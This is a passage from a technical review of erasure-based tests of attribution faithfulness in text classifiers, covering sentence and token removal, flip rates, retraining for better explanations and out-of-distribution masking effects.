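The formula also suggests why. If a sentence's vector is close to the document vector, $h - h_t$ is small, and removing the sentence changes little, however high its weight. This can happen when several sentences support the same label. Serrano and Smith also compared how much removing the top sentence and removing a random one changed the whole set of label probabilities. Removing the top sentence nearly always had the larger effect, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher.

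In 2.7% of the Amazon reviews, removing the sentence with the most attention left the network's decision unchanged, but removing a random other sentence flipped it. Texts like these are the clearest evidence against using attention to rank sentences by importance. The true share of such reviews is probably higher, because the test tried only one other sentence per review. If a typical case had three other sentences and only one of them mattered, a random draw would find it a third of the time, and the true share would be near 8%.

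A second set of results supports this. Serrano and Smith repeated the test using their two other rankings, by gradient and by the product of gradient and attention weight, to choose the top sentence. They also trained networks without the recurrent layers, so that each sentence vector contained no information from neighboring sentences. The table gives the single-sentence flip rate, in percent, for each version.

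| Dataset | Recurrent, top by attention | Recurrent, top by gradient | Recurrent, top by product | No recurrent layers, top by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| IMDB | 14.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 41.4 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 39.6 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 26.4 |

On Amazon, removing the sentence ranked first by the gradient flipped the decision in 15.1% of reviews, compared with 10.3% for attention. So in at least 4.8% of reviews, removing some sentence would have changed the label, but attention ranked another sentence first. With the gradient ranking, the share of texts in which only the random removal flipped the decision fell to between 0.2% and 0.6%. But even the best of these rankings left more than 80% of decisions unchanged on every dataset, so a poor choice of sentence can explain only part of the low flip rates. Deleting each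 sentence in turn would give the highest possible flip rate, and comparing the rankings with it would show how large that part is.

The last column shows a possible problem with internal erasure. Recurrent layers mix the sentences, so zeroing one sentence's weight leaves traces of it in the other vectors, which deleting it from the text would remove. Networks without recurrent layers have no such traces, and their flip rates are at least twice as high. However, they are different classifiers and slightly less accurate (46.1% against 50.3% on IMDB, for example). Serrano and Smith suggest that these networks' decisions are more fragile in general. The control is consistent with this, since removing a random sentence on Amazon flipped 19.8% of decisions, compared with 5.4% for the recurrent network. The missing traces and the general fragility may both contribute to the higher flip rates.

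Fine-grained ratings also make flips easier. On IMDB, a change from eight stars to nine counts as a flip, just like a change from eight to one. The topic labels in Yahoo Answers aren't points on a scale, which may be one reason that dataset has the lowest flip rate of the four.

### Redundant and necessary sentences

Nearly 90% of the Yahoo Answers questions kept their label after either removal, but the network may still have used the top sentence in some of them. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sports may indicate its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

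Sometimes removing either of two sentences would flip the decision. Take an invented hotel review: "There is a disco under the bedrooms. We had come for a quiet week." Neither sentence is a complaint by itself, and a classifier might need both to predict "negative".

For a decision that could depend on two sentences, A and B, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| How the decision depends on A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
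|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | No flip | No flip | Flip |
| Both are necessary | Flip | Flip | Flip |
| Only A matters | Flip | No flip | Flip |
| Neither matters | No flip | No flip | No flip |

The single-removal columns are identical in the first and last rows, although the classifier uses both sentences in one row and neither in the other. The classifier may therefore have used a sentence even if removing it doesn't flip the decision. Other evidence may have supported the same label, or the margin may have been too large for removing one sentence to change the label. A flip shows that the sentence was necessary given the rest of the text, or that its removal disturbed the classifier in some other way.

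Whether a sentence is necessary also depends on the rest of the text. If the hotel review continued with "We slept two hours and left", that sentence alone might be enough for "negative", in which case the first two sentences would no longer be necessary, even though they hadn't changed.

Removing pairs of sentences distinguishes the case in the first row from the case in the last. A review of 16 sentences has a manageable 120 pairs, but removing a pair won't flip the label if three sentences can each support it alone. Keeping only sentence A is another check, as long as one compares the result with the label of the empty text.

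Redundancy and necessity also affect the random control. Suppose a text has five sentences, exactly two are necessary, and the attribution correctly ranks one of them first. A sentence drawn at random from the other four will be the second necessary one a quarter of the time, and removing it will flip the decision just as removing the top-ranked sentence does. These cases raise the control's flip rate even though the ranking is correct.

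Even when only the random removal flips the decision, the attribution can be partly right. Suppose a classifier predicts "sports" if a question names a team in sentence A or sentence B and also asks about a score in sentence C. When all three are present, only C is necessary. An attribution that ranks A first fails the flip test, while the random control passes if it removes C. The attribution is wrong about which sentence was necessary, but the classifier did use A.

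### Removing sentences from transformer inputs

Most of the evidence from transformers concerns changes in probability. Chlenski and colleagues tested when an open language model can stand in for a closed one by making the same deletions in the inputs of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question with "true" or "false". They measured the log-odds $\ell$, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", and scored each sentence by how much $\ell$ fell when they deleted it.

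For each pair of models, they then computed the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The median was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, because the open models, which gave identical outputs every time, showed a similar one (0.399 for sentences, 0.165 for words). Part of the agreement on sentences came from deletions of the instructions or the question, but with passage sentences alone the median was still 0.404.

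Different models thus respond more similarly to the loss of a sentence than to the loss of a word. This is a reason to use sentences if the goal is to learn about one model from another. But two models can differ in how they respond to a deleted word, and accurate scores would show that difference, so the greater similarity isn't evidence that sentence scores are more faithful.

Chlenski and colleagues report no flips, but their quantities determine when one would occur. They define a sentence's support as the amount by which deleting it moves the log-odds $\ell$ away from the model's answer. The answer flips when the support is greater than $|\ell|$. If a model answers "true" with $\ell = 3$, deleting a sentence with support 2 lowers $\ell$ to 1, and the answer stays "true". Deleting a sentence with support 4 lowers $\ell$ to $-1$, and the answer becomes "false".

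Many answers had no strongly supporting sentence. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly the best passage sentence supported the answer from Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model. In the top third, the same sentence was most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Qwen's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.29 with support, so its most confident answers tended, if anything, to depend less on any one sentence.

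Whether the answer was "true" or "false" also mattered. The open model answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the questions in the top third. A passage usually states a true claim in one sentence, but a "false" answer often rests on what the passage leaves out, which no deletion can remove. A single-sentence flip test on such data should therefore find fewer flips among "false" answers, even if the attribution is perfect.

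Their data are also relevant to the choice between scoring sentences directly and combining token scores. They added up attention over the tokens of each sentence and compared the totals with the effects of deleting the sentence. For passage sentences, the two simplest ways of pooling attention across the model explained 12% to 14% of the variance in the size of the effect, or 9% to 11% after a correction for length. They explained about 3% of the variance when the direction of the effect was also counted. The attention came from one model and the deletion effects from another, so these comparisons don't show how well attention explains the model it comes from.

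Zafar and colleagues tested robustness instead of erasing top-ranked sentences. They trained two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting weights and made the same predictions, then measured how much the copies' top-ranked sentences or tokens overlapped. For a BERT model on IMDB, the overlap was higher for sentences than for tokens. They also compared the trained model with a copy whose final layers they had randomized. A good method should rank the text differently for these two models. Their top 25% of sentences did not overlap at all in almost half of the reviews, while the overlap for tokens was much higher.

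The second result is weaker than it looks, because small sets often fail to overlap by chance. In a ten-sentence review, two random choices of two sentences don't overlap 62% of the time, while two random choices of 50 tokens out of 200 almost always do. The first result doesn't have this problem, but stability is different from faithfulness. If two classifiers agree on every label but rely on different sentences, which is possible, faithful attributions for them would also differ.

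Sentence removal is common in research on court judgments, which are long and which lawyers discuss fact by fact. BERT can only process a limited length of text, so classifiers built on it split a judgment into chunks, encode each chunk and combine the results. Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024), in *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, used this structure to find important sentences in cases from the Supreme Court of India. They first masked each chunk and recorded how much the classifier's loss rose, measured against the label it originally predicted. Then they masked each sentence within a chunk, recorded the rise in loss and multiplied it by the chunk's score.

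Prasad and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with passages that five legal experts had selected in 56 cases. With one of their two classifiers, the rankings matched the experts' selections better than an earlier method did on almost every measure. This comparison tests plausibility, and removing a high-scoring sentence may not flip the decision. The sentence scores come from the first-level model, which was trained separately and processes one chunk at a time. Removing a sentence could change the prediction for its chunk without changing the decision on the whole judgment.

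In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights with LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text. They masked spans of tokens rather than sentences and measured normalized versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The selected spans scored well on these measures but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave, so the spans may be faithful without being plausible.

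They also measured how masking changed the classifier's F1 score, which summarizes its accuracy against the court's actual rulings. The change in F1 is closer to a flip rate because it depends only on labels, but it can hide flips. If masking turns 50 correct predictions into wrong ones and 50 wrong ones into correct ones, F1 may hardly change although 100 decisions have flipped.

In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) deleted one to four sentences at a time from 74 cases of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, without marking where they had been. They counted the deleted sentences as supporting the classifier's prediction if its confidence fell, and as opposing it if its confidence rose. They then compared these labels with the judgments of legal experts. The best F1 score for supporting sentences was 48.5 out of 100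 in French, 27.0 in German and 19.7 in Italian, and no score for opposing sentences reached 4.

Using only the direction of the change ignores its size. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 and one from 0.55 to 0.45 both count as support, although only the second would flip a two-label decision. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would account for the size of the change. Redundancy probably adds noise too. If a judgment mentions the same fact three times, deleting one mention may barely change the confidence, and the direction of such a small change means little.

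They did count flips when they replaced the name of the lower court with that of another court. The name averages seven words in a text of about 350 and should make no difference to the outcome. Between 0.12% and 4.92% of predictions flipped, depending on the classifier, the language and the direction of the change. The highest figure was for Italian cases, with a classifier trained on all three languages together. A swap leaves an ordinary sentence in place, so damaged text is unlikely to explain these flips. The flips are rare, but in each one the prediction depended on which lower court had heard the case.

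## How often removing one token is enough, and how many it takes

Removing the most-attended sentence left about nine in ten decisions unchanged in Serrano and Smith's networks. They therefore kept removing items in order of rank until the label changed, and recorded the share of items removed.

They did this for 24 networks, six on each of their four datasets. Half were hierarchical, with a final attention layer that weighs sentences, and half were "flat", with a single attention layer that weighs every word in the text. Each design came in three versions: one with a recurrent encoder, which mixes information across the whole sequence; one with a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only a few neighbors on either side; and one with no encoder.

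### Attention against other rankings of the same items

Removing items in order of attention weight usually flipped the decision after fewer removals than a random order, but often took many more than ordering by gradient. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test inputs. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many inputs as the attention order did. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often saved a few more removals.

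These results count against attention even if the gradient ranking is far from the best. If a decision flips after nine removals in order of attention weight but after three in order of gradient, the attention ranking required at least six more removals than necessary. One such case proves little, but the same pattern in a majority of test inputs is strong evidence that high attention weights don't identify the smallest set of items that the decision depends on.

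The flat networks weigh hundreds of words, too many to search exhaustively for the true minimum. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, faced a similar problem when they looked for the best ranking of the words in a sentence. Their sentences averaged 19 words, which can be ordered in about $10^{17}$ ways. They used a beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps only the 100 most promising partial rankings. The search optimized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency instead of flips. On that measure it scored 0.72, while LIME, the best of five standard methods, scored 0.65.

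For the hierarchical networks, though, an exact search looks feasible. A four-sentence Amazon review has only 15 possible sets of sentences to remove, and testing each set requires rerunning only the last layer. Serrano and Smith used substitute rankings for both designs, so we don't know how many more removals attention's ranking needed than the true minimum, even for the networks where that minimum could be computed.

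Attention is also at a disadvantage in this test because its weights have no sign. A sentence that is evidence against the predicted label may get a high weight, and removing it strengthens the decision. The gradient ranking puts such a sentence near the end. Serrano and Smith acknowledge a weaker interpretation of attention, in which high weights mark whatever pushes the network toward any label. A late flip wouldn't count against attention under that interpretation, but it does count against the common practice of showing attention weights as the reasons for the predicted label.

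The gradient's advantage comes mostly from decisions that need several removals. When Serrano and Smith removed only the top item, the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24 networks. The product of gradient and attention weight did better than attention in all 24, so its top item is a safer choice than the top item from either measure alone.

### Late flips and the role of the encoder

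Under every ranking, many decisions flipped only after a large share of the words had been removed. For some combinations of network and ranking, the median fraction of words removed before the decision flipped was at or near 1, so half of the inputs kept their label until almost nothing was left. The flat networks with recurrent encoders were among the slowest to flip. Softmax attention typically gives large weights to only a few words, but removing those often wasn't enough, and many words with tiny weights had to be removed too. A set of hundreds of words would hardly be usable as an explanation, even if it were minimal.

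Serrano and Smith suspected that so many removals were needed partly because recurrent encoders leave traces of each word in the vectors of other words. Decisions flipped after far fewer removals in flat networks with convolutional encoders, which spread information over only a few words, and after fewer still in flat networks without encoders. In the flat Amazon network without an encoder, only 0.5% to 12.4% of reviews, depending on the ranking, needed more than half of their words removed before the decision flipped.

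But removing tokens in random order also flipped the decisions of most networks without encoders sooner, especially on Amazon, which again suggests that their decisions are more fragile in general. The smaller fraction of tokens needed to flip them is therefore poor evidence that attention explains these networks better. Comparing rankings within each network gives better evidence. Attention usually did worse than the gradient in networks with an encoder, but about as well or better in those without one.

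### Removing tokens from the text itself

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the same three attention-based rankings but deleted the tokens from the input, which also removes their traces from the other vectors. They used five datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), tweets that may mention a side effect of a drug (ADR), IMDB film reviews, business and world news (AG), and hospital discharge summaries labeled for anemia (MIMIC). Each classifier had one of five encoders: two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), a convolutional network (CNN), a network that processes each token separately (MLP), or a transformer (BERT). They built one version of each classifier with "tanh" attention and another with "dot" attention, and trained every version three times.

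The table gives their results for the ordinary classifiers, averaged over the datasets and both kinds of attention.

| Encoder | Top token flips: attention | Top token flips: gradient | Top token flips: product | Fraction to flip: attention | Fraction to flip: gradient | Fraction to flip: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 6.2% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
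| GRU | 6.2% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| MLP | 8.0% | 9.8% | 13.7% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CNN | 9.3% | 10.1% | 13.9% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With BERT, deleting the top token changed about one decision in twenty, and changing the label required deleting more than half of the tokens on average. In every row, the product does at least as well as the other two rankings on both measures, which agrees with Serrano and Smith.

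The single-token rates would be easier to interpret alongside the maximum possible rate. Zhou and Shah proved that leave-one-out reaches this maximum on two-label datasets like these. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran leave-one-out, which they call word omission, but they report only its fraction to flip. So 5.7% might be close to the best any ranking could do with BERT, or well below it.

They also report fractions for other methods on the same BERT classifiers. Averaged over the datasets and both kinds of attention, these are 0.44 for leave-one-out, 0.55 for integrated gradients and 0.73 for gradient times input. The attention-based rankings, at 0.52 to 0.59, fall between leave-one-out and gradient times input. Leave-one-out flips decisions with fewer deletions, so BERT's late flips under the other rankings are partly due to those rankings.

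Differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that attention becomes more important to a model when the encoder mixes in less context, which would explain why MLP and CNN do better than BERT. But BERT was the most accurate encoder on four of the five datasets (an F1 of about 0.91 on SST, against about 0.76 for the others). If it was also more confident, its decisions would flip later under any ranking. Chrysostomou and Aletras report neither margins nor results for random orders, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

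### Text length and the kind of task

The next table gives the scores by dataset for ordinary classifiers and the product ranking. The last column is the fraction to flip multiplied by the average length. It is a rough guide, since BERT didn't read the discharge summaries in full.

| Dataset | Average words | Top token flips | Fraction to flip | Approximate tokens to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 24.1% | 0.33 | 7 |
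| ADR | 22 | 6.0% | 0.77 | 17 |
| AG | 34 | 5.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
| IMDB | 185 | 10.3% | 0.17 | 31 |
| MIMIC | 2,180 | 4.3% | 0.10 | 218 |

The discharge summaries have the best fraction to flip, but removing a single token flips the decision least often, and they need by far the most deletions. An SST sentence has about twenty words, and only one of them may express an opinion. A discharge summary has more than a thousand, so when one mention of a condition is removed, other passages probably still mention it.

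The difference between SST and ADR probably comes from the task. Their texts are almost equally long, so length can't explain it. A classifier that labels a tweet as mentioning no side effect may be relying on the absence of words describing one, as with the "false" answers in BoolQ, so removing tokens may never flip the decision for many of these tweets.

The apparent gap between two attribution methods can also depend on the dataset. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used an editor model to replace highly ranked tokens in the inputs of generative classifiers. With one editor, replacing tokens ranked highly by gradient length flipped 67.5% of decisions on a version of SST, compared with 32.0% for gradient times input. On AG News, the rates were nearly equal, at 22.0% and 21.5%.

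The best ranking method varies between inputs, even within a dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, computed several rankings for each text and kept the one whose top tokens changed the model's output most when masked. Compared with the best single method, this raised normalized comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.59 on one reading-comprehension dataset and from 0.28 to 0.41 on AG News. Some increase was inevitable, since they chose the rankings by nearly the same quantity they then measured. Still, the size of the increase suggests that a method with a worse average flip score can have the better ranking on many inputs.

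### Retraining the classifier to improve its explanations

Chrysostomou and Aletras's main proposal, task scaling, changes the classifier. It multiplies each encoder vector $h_i$ not only by its attention weight $\alpha_i$ but also by a factor $s_{x_i}$, which depends only on the word and not on its context:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

The classifier learns this factor during training, much as a bag-of-words model learns one weight per word. The aim is to make the text's representation depend less on context, so that the scores refer more directly to individual words. In the linear version, the factor is the sum of the word's embedding components multiplied by a number learned for that word. The feature-wise version learns a separate weight for each component, and the convolutional version passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network.

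Here are the results for the linear version, before and after adding the mechanism.

| Encoder | Top token flips: attention | Top token flips: product | Fraction to flip: attention | Fraction to flip: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% → 6.2% | 5.7% → 8.0% | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.29 |
| LSTM | 6.2% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 12.8% | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.20 |
| GRU | 6.2% → 5.7% | 8.3% → 14.2% | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.16 |
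| MLP | 8.0% → 6.0% | 13.7% → 14.6% | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| CNN | 9.3% → 6.2% | 13.9% → 14.7% | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.16 |

The product ranking improved for every encoder. On the discharge summaries, the average number of deletions needed to flip the decision fell from about 220 to 44. But plain attention's single-token rate fell for every encoder except BERT, and its fraction to flip rose slightly for MLP and CNN.

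This may be because, in the formula, a token's contribution now depends on both $\alpha_i$ and $s_{x_i}$, while ranking by attention uses only $\alpha_i$. A word with weight 0.1 and scaling factor 3 can matter more than one with weight 0.2 and scaling factor 1, yet attention ranks it lower. Gradient-based rankings don't have this problem because the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the scaling factor.

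The convolutional version made the product worse with BERT, lowering its single-token rate from 5.7% to 4.0% and raising its fraction to flip from 0.52 to 0.57. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that BERT's embeddings contain more duplicate information, which this version doesn't handle well.

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) changed how transformers are trained and kept their design the same. The TextRank algorithm first scores the words of each text without using the labels. It links words that occur near each other and gives high scores to words linked to other high-scoring words. During training, a penalty then pushes the model's last-layer attention toward these scores. They used BERT for three datasets, a scientific-text version of BERT for Evidence Inference (questions about the results of clinical trials), and RoBERTa, a closely related model, for the reading-comprehension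 dataset MultiRC.

They deleted tokens in steps of 5% of the text. The table gives the average fraction of the text they had to delete to flip the decision for two of their four attribution methods, with a random deletion order for comparison.

| Dataset | Random order, ordinary model | Attention, ordinary | Attention, retrained | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, retrained |
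|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The fraction of tokens removed to flip the decision fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of four methods and five datasets, all except attention on AG News. On Evidence Inference it fell from 0.25 to 0.14, which means about 40 fewer tokens removed per text.

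### A better explanation or an easier model to flip

Palikhe and colleagues take an attribution to be more faithful when removing a smaller fraction of tokens flips the decision. That is reasonable when comparing two rankings on one model. After retraining, however, a decision may flip sooner because of either the new ranking or the new model.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give an example in which comprehensiveness differs because of the model alone. Two linear models each take four yes-or-no features and output 1.0 when all four are present. One weights the features 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other weights them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are the true attributions, so both explanations are perfectly faithful, but comprehensiveness averaged over all depths of removal is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

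Flip scores differ even more, although both rankings are flawless. Suppose the decision changes when the output drops below 0.5. Flipping it takes two removals in the model with the spread-out weights (the tokens weighted 0.4 and 0.3) and one in the other (the token weighted 0.7). The fractions to flip are therefore 0.50 and 0.25, and the single-token flip rates are 0 and 1.

A model can also flip easily without having learned anything. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop after another. In one of them, perturbing the stop with the highest attribution flipped 47% of decisions. The same test flipped 27% when the network had random weights. The log-probability fell by an average of only 0.01 in the random network, compared with 6.18 in the trained one. The random network's options were presumably so close to a tie that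 a small disturbance could change the choice. Training raised the flip rate by a factor of 1.7 in this design and by about 3.5 or more in other designs, so comparing the designs by flip rate alone would have been misleading.

Some evidence supports Chrysostomou and Aletras's interpretation. Accuracy stayed about the same in both studies, so the retrained models hadn't just become bad classifiers. The gains with task scaling recur across encoders and datasets, and the product's fraction to flip also varied less between inputs. In the salience study, they also trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked 10% or 20% of each text. Using the retrained models' attention to choose the tokens raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on SemEval. F1 didn't improve on the other three datasets, where the ordinary models' selections already did nearly as well as the full text. This check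 doesn't depend on flips, but it tests whether the tokens are informative about the task, not whether the original model used them.

But models with similar accuracy can have different margins, and their accuracy wasn't always similar. On SST, the F1 of BERT with dot attention fell from 0.91 to 0.85 with the feature-wise version of task scaling, which gave BERT its best flip scores overall. The convolutional version kept BERT's F1 on SST at 0.91 but made BERT's flip scores worse.

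On the tweets, with an LSTM encoder and tanh attention, the ordinary classifier had a fraction to flip of 0.82 for leave-one-out, 0.81 for gradient times input and 0.80 for integrated gradients. Because three different rankings got almost the same score, the model probably determines the score. With the linear version of task scaling, the scores fell to 0.54, 0.42 and 0.34. None of these methods ranks tokens by attention, so the obvious common cause is a change in the model. For example, task scaling might have made decisions flip on tweets where they never did before.

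A headline comparison in the task-scaling study changes both the model and the attribution method. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that the product ranking on task-scaled models beat three other methods on ordinary models in 40 of 50 cases. For BERT on IMDB with tanh attention, flipping the decision required removing 0.43 of the tokens with integrated gradients on the ordinary model, and 0.07 with the product on the task-scaled one. But with integrated gradients on the task-scaled model, it required only 0.16, so three quarters of the difference appeared when only the model changed.

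The comparison within the task-scaled models is more reliable, though the differences are smaller. With tanh attention, the product had a lower fraction than integrated gradients in 21 of the 25 combinations of dataset and encoder, usually by less than 0.05, so it seems to give the better ranking for these models.

The retraining also did not help every method. On the discharge summaries, with a GRU encoder and tanh attention, the fraction of tokens that had to be removed to flip the decision rose from 0.20 to 0.46 for leave-one-out and fell from 0.24 to 0.01 for gradient times input. If the retraining had only made the model more brittle, the fraction should have fallen for both, so it must also have changed which methods can find the decisive words.

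The salience study's results are similarly mixed. On Evidence Inference, integrated gradients improved from 0.42 to 0.33, although the training penalty applied only to attention. This suggests that the model became easier to flip, or at least that its evidence became more concentrated. But attention improved more, from 0.25 to 0.14. It needed 60% as many tokens as integrated gradients before retraining and 42% afterward. Each percentage compares two rankings on the same model, so the change between them is better evidence that the attention ranking improved than the drop in attention's own score.

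Chrysostomou and Aletras's choice of penalty strength is a further reason for caution. They tried three values and kept the one with the lowest fraction to flip on development data, which favors models that flip easily for whatever reason. The test data were separate, though, so the result isn't an accident of the sample.

Testing a random order on the retrained models would help show whether retraining improved attention's ranking. On the ordinary Evidence Inference model, flipping the decision took 0.25 of the tokens in attention order and 0.51 in random order, a ratio of about one half. If a random order still takes 0.51 after retraining, attention's 0.14 is a large improvement in the ranking. If it takes only 0.29, the ratio is still about one half, and attention's advantage over chance has not grown. The study lists random scores only once for each dataset, with the ordinary models,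 and its appendix repeats the same five numbers beside results for models retrained in other ways. The task-scaling study includes no random order.

Even a random control wouldn't make the comparison entirely fair. In the example with the two linear models, removing tokens in random order takes 2.67 removals on average to flip the model with spread-out weights and 2.5 to flip the model with concentrated weights. Following the true rankings takes 2 and 1, or 75% and 40% of the random averages. Both rankings are perfect, but the one for the model with concentrated weights still looks much better.

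Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the highest and lowest scores that any ranking could get on each input and rescaling the actual score to that range. Both true rankings then score 1. The limits also differ between real models. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, and rescaling could change which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. Their method applies to changes in probability, but one could rescale the fraction to flip in the same way, using beam search to estimate the shortest possible flip for each retrained model.

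## Whether the flip comes from lost evidence or from unnatural text

Deleting "wonderful" from "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful" leaves "The plot drags but the acting is". Suppose this changes the classifier's prediction from "positive" to "negative". It may have relied on "wonderful", as the flip test assumes. But it learned from complete sentences and may happen to label unfinished ones negative, so deleting a word it had not relied on could also flip the decision.

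An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model trained on. A network's behavior on such inputs is hard to predict because training never corrected its answers there. This problem especially affects the fraction to flip. With BERT and attention-based rankings, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete more than half of the tokens on average to flip the decision, leaving text that resembles few training texts.

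### Ways to erase a word

The table shows six ways to erase "wonderful" from the example.

| Method | What the classifier receives | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot drags but the acting is" | An unfinished, shorter sentence |
| Mask symbol | The sentence with a mask symbol in eighth place | The word's position and a sign that a word is missing |
| Unknown-word symbol | The sentence with the tokenizer's symbol for unreadable text in eighth place | The word's position and a sign of something strange there |
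| Zero vector | The sentence with an all-zero embedding in eighth place | The position, filled by a vector that belongs to no word |
| Zeroed attention | The full sentence, but the other tokens can't draw on the eighth | An empty position |
| Fluent replacement | "The plot drags but the acting is superb", or "wooden" | A normal sentence, plus whatever the new word contributes |

How odd the edited text is depends on the word and the model as well as the method. Deleting "wonderful" from "a wonderful film" leaves an ordinary phrase. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, pretrained to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol, so the symbol is not new to them. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually hides only 12% or 15% of the tokens, while an erasure test may hide all of them. Fine-tuning on ordinary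 text is also likely to make the model lose what it learned about the symbol.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five methods of erasing tokens on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, training ten copies of each classifier for every condition. They erased the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each method and measured accuracy, so any difference in accuracy between methods came from how they erased the tokens.

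The mask symbol and zeroed attention lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, a version of the film-review sentences with two labels, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did. Deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than zeroed attention did. The fifth method, which averages the classifier's predictions over many words that BERT suggests for the gaps, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how normal the input is to the model, but this proxy is doubtful for the fifth method because the suggested words can be evidence for another label. Accuracy would then fall even if every filled-in text were natural.

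There is still no standard way to remove tokens. *DMDIntel* (August 2026) proposes a new attribution method for large language models and tests it by replacing the top-ranked tokens with whitespace characters.

### Masking BERT and RoBERTa until they flip

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, measured how much the fraction to flip varies between similar classifiers. They took one BERT and one RoBERTa classifier for each of four datasets, ranked each input's tokens by integrated gradients, and replaced the tokens one at a time with the unknown-word symbol until the label changed. Inputs that never flipped counted as 1. The table gives their scores converted to the fraction to flip. Its last column, calculated from the two before it, covers only the inputs that flipped.

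| Dataset | Model | F1 | Fraction to flip | Never flipped | Fraction among those that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT | 91.0 | 0.51 | 35.0% | 0.24 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 0.55 | 35.5% | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | BERT | 90.3 | 0.70 | 9.0% | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 0.88 | 86.0% | 0.16 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | BERT | 83.6 | 0.90 | 88.0% | 0.14 |
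| Civil Comments (toxicity) | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 0.95 | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Tweets on climate change | BERT | 65.0 | 0.32 | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| Tweets on climate change | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 0.28 | 14.0% | 0.16 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but BERT has a much lower fraction to flip. The last column reverses the order: when RoBERTa flipped at all, it did so after losing about 16% of the tokens, compared with 67% for BERT. Its average of 0.88 mostly reflects the 86% of comments that never flipped. (The comments that flipped RoBERTa may not be typical, so 0.16 doesn't make its attributions better either.)

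About 91% of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Yet 91% of BERT's decisions flipped. One would expect this if BERT labeled a row of unknown-word symbols toxic and RoBERTa labeled it harmless. If so, most of BERT's flips came from how it treats a meaningless string and had little to do with the attribution.

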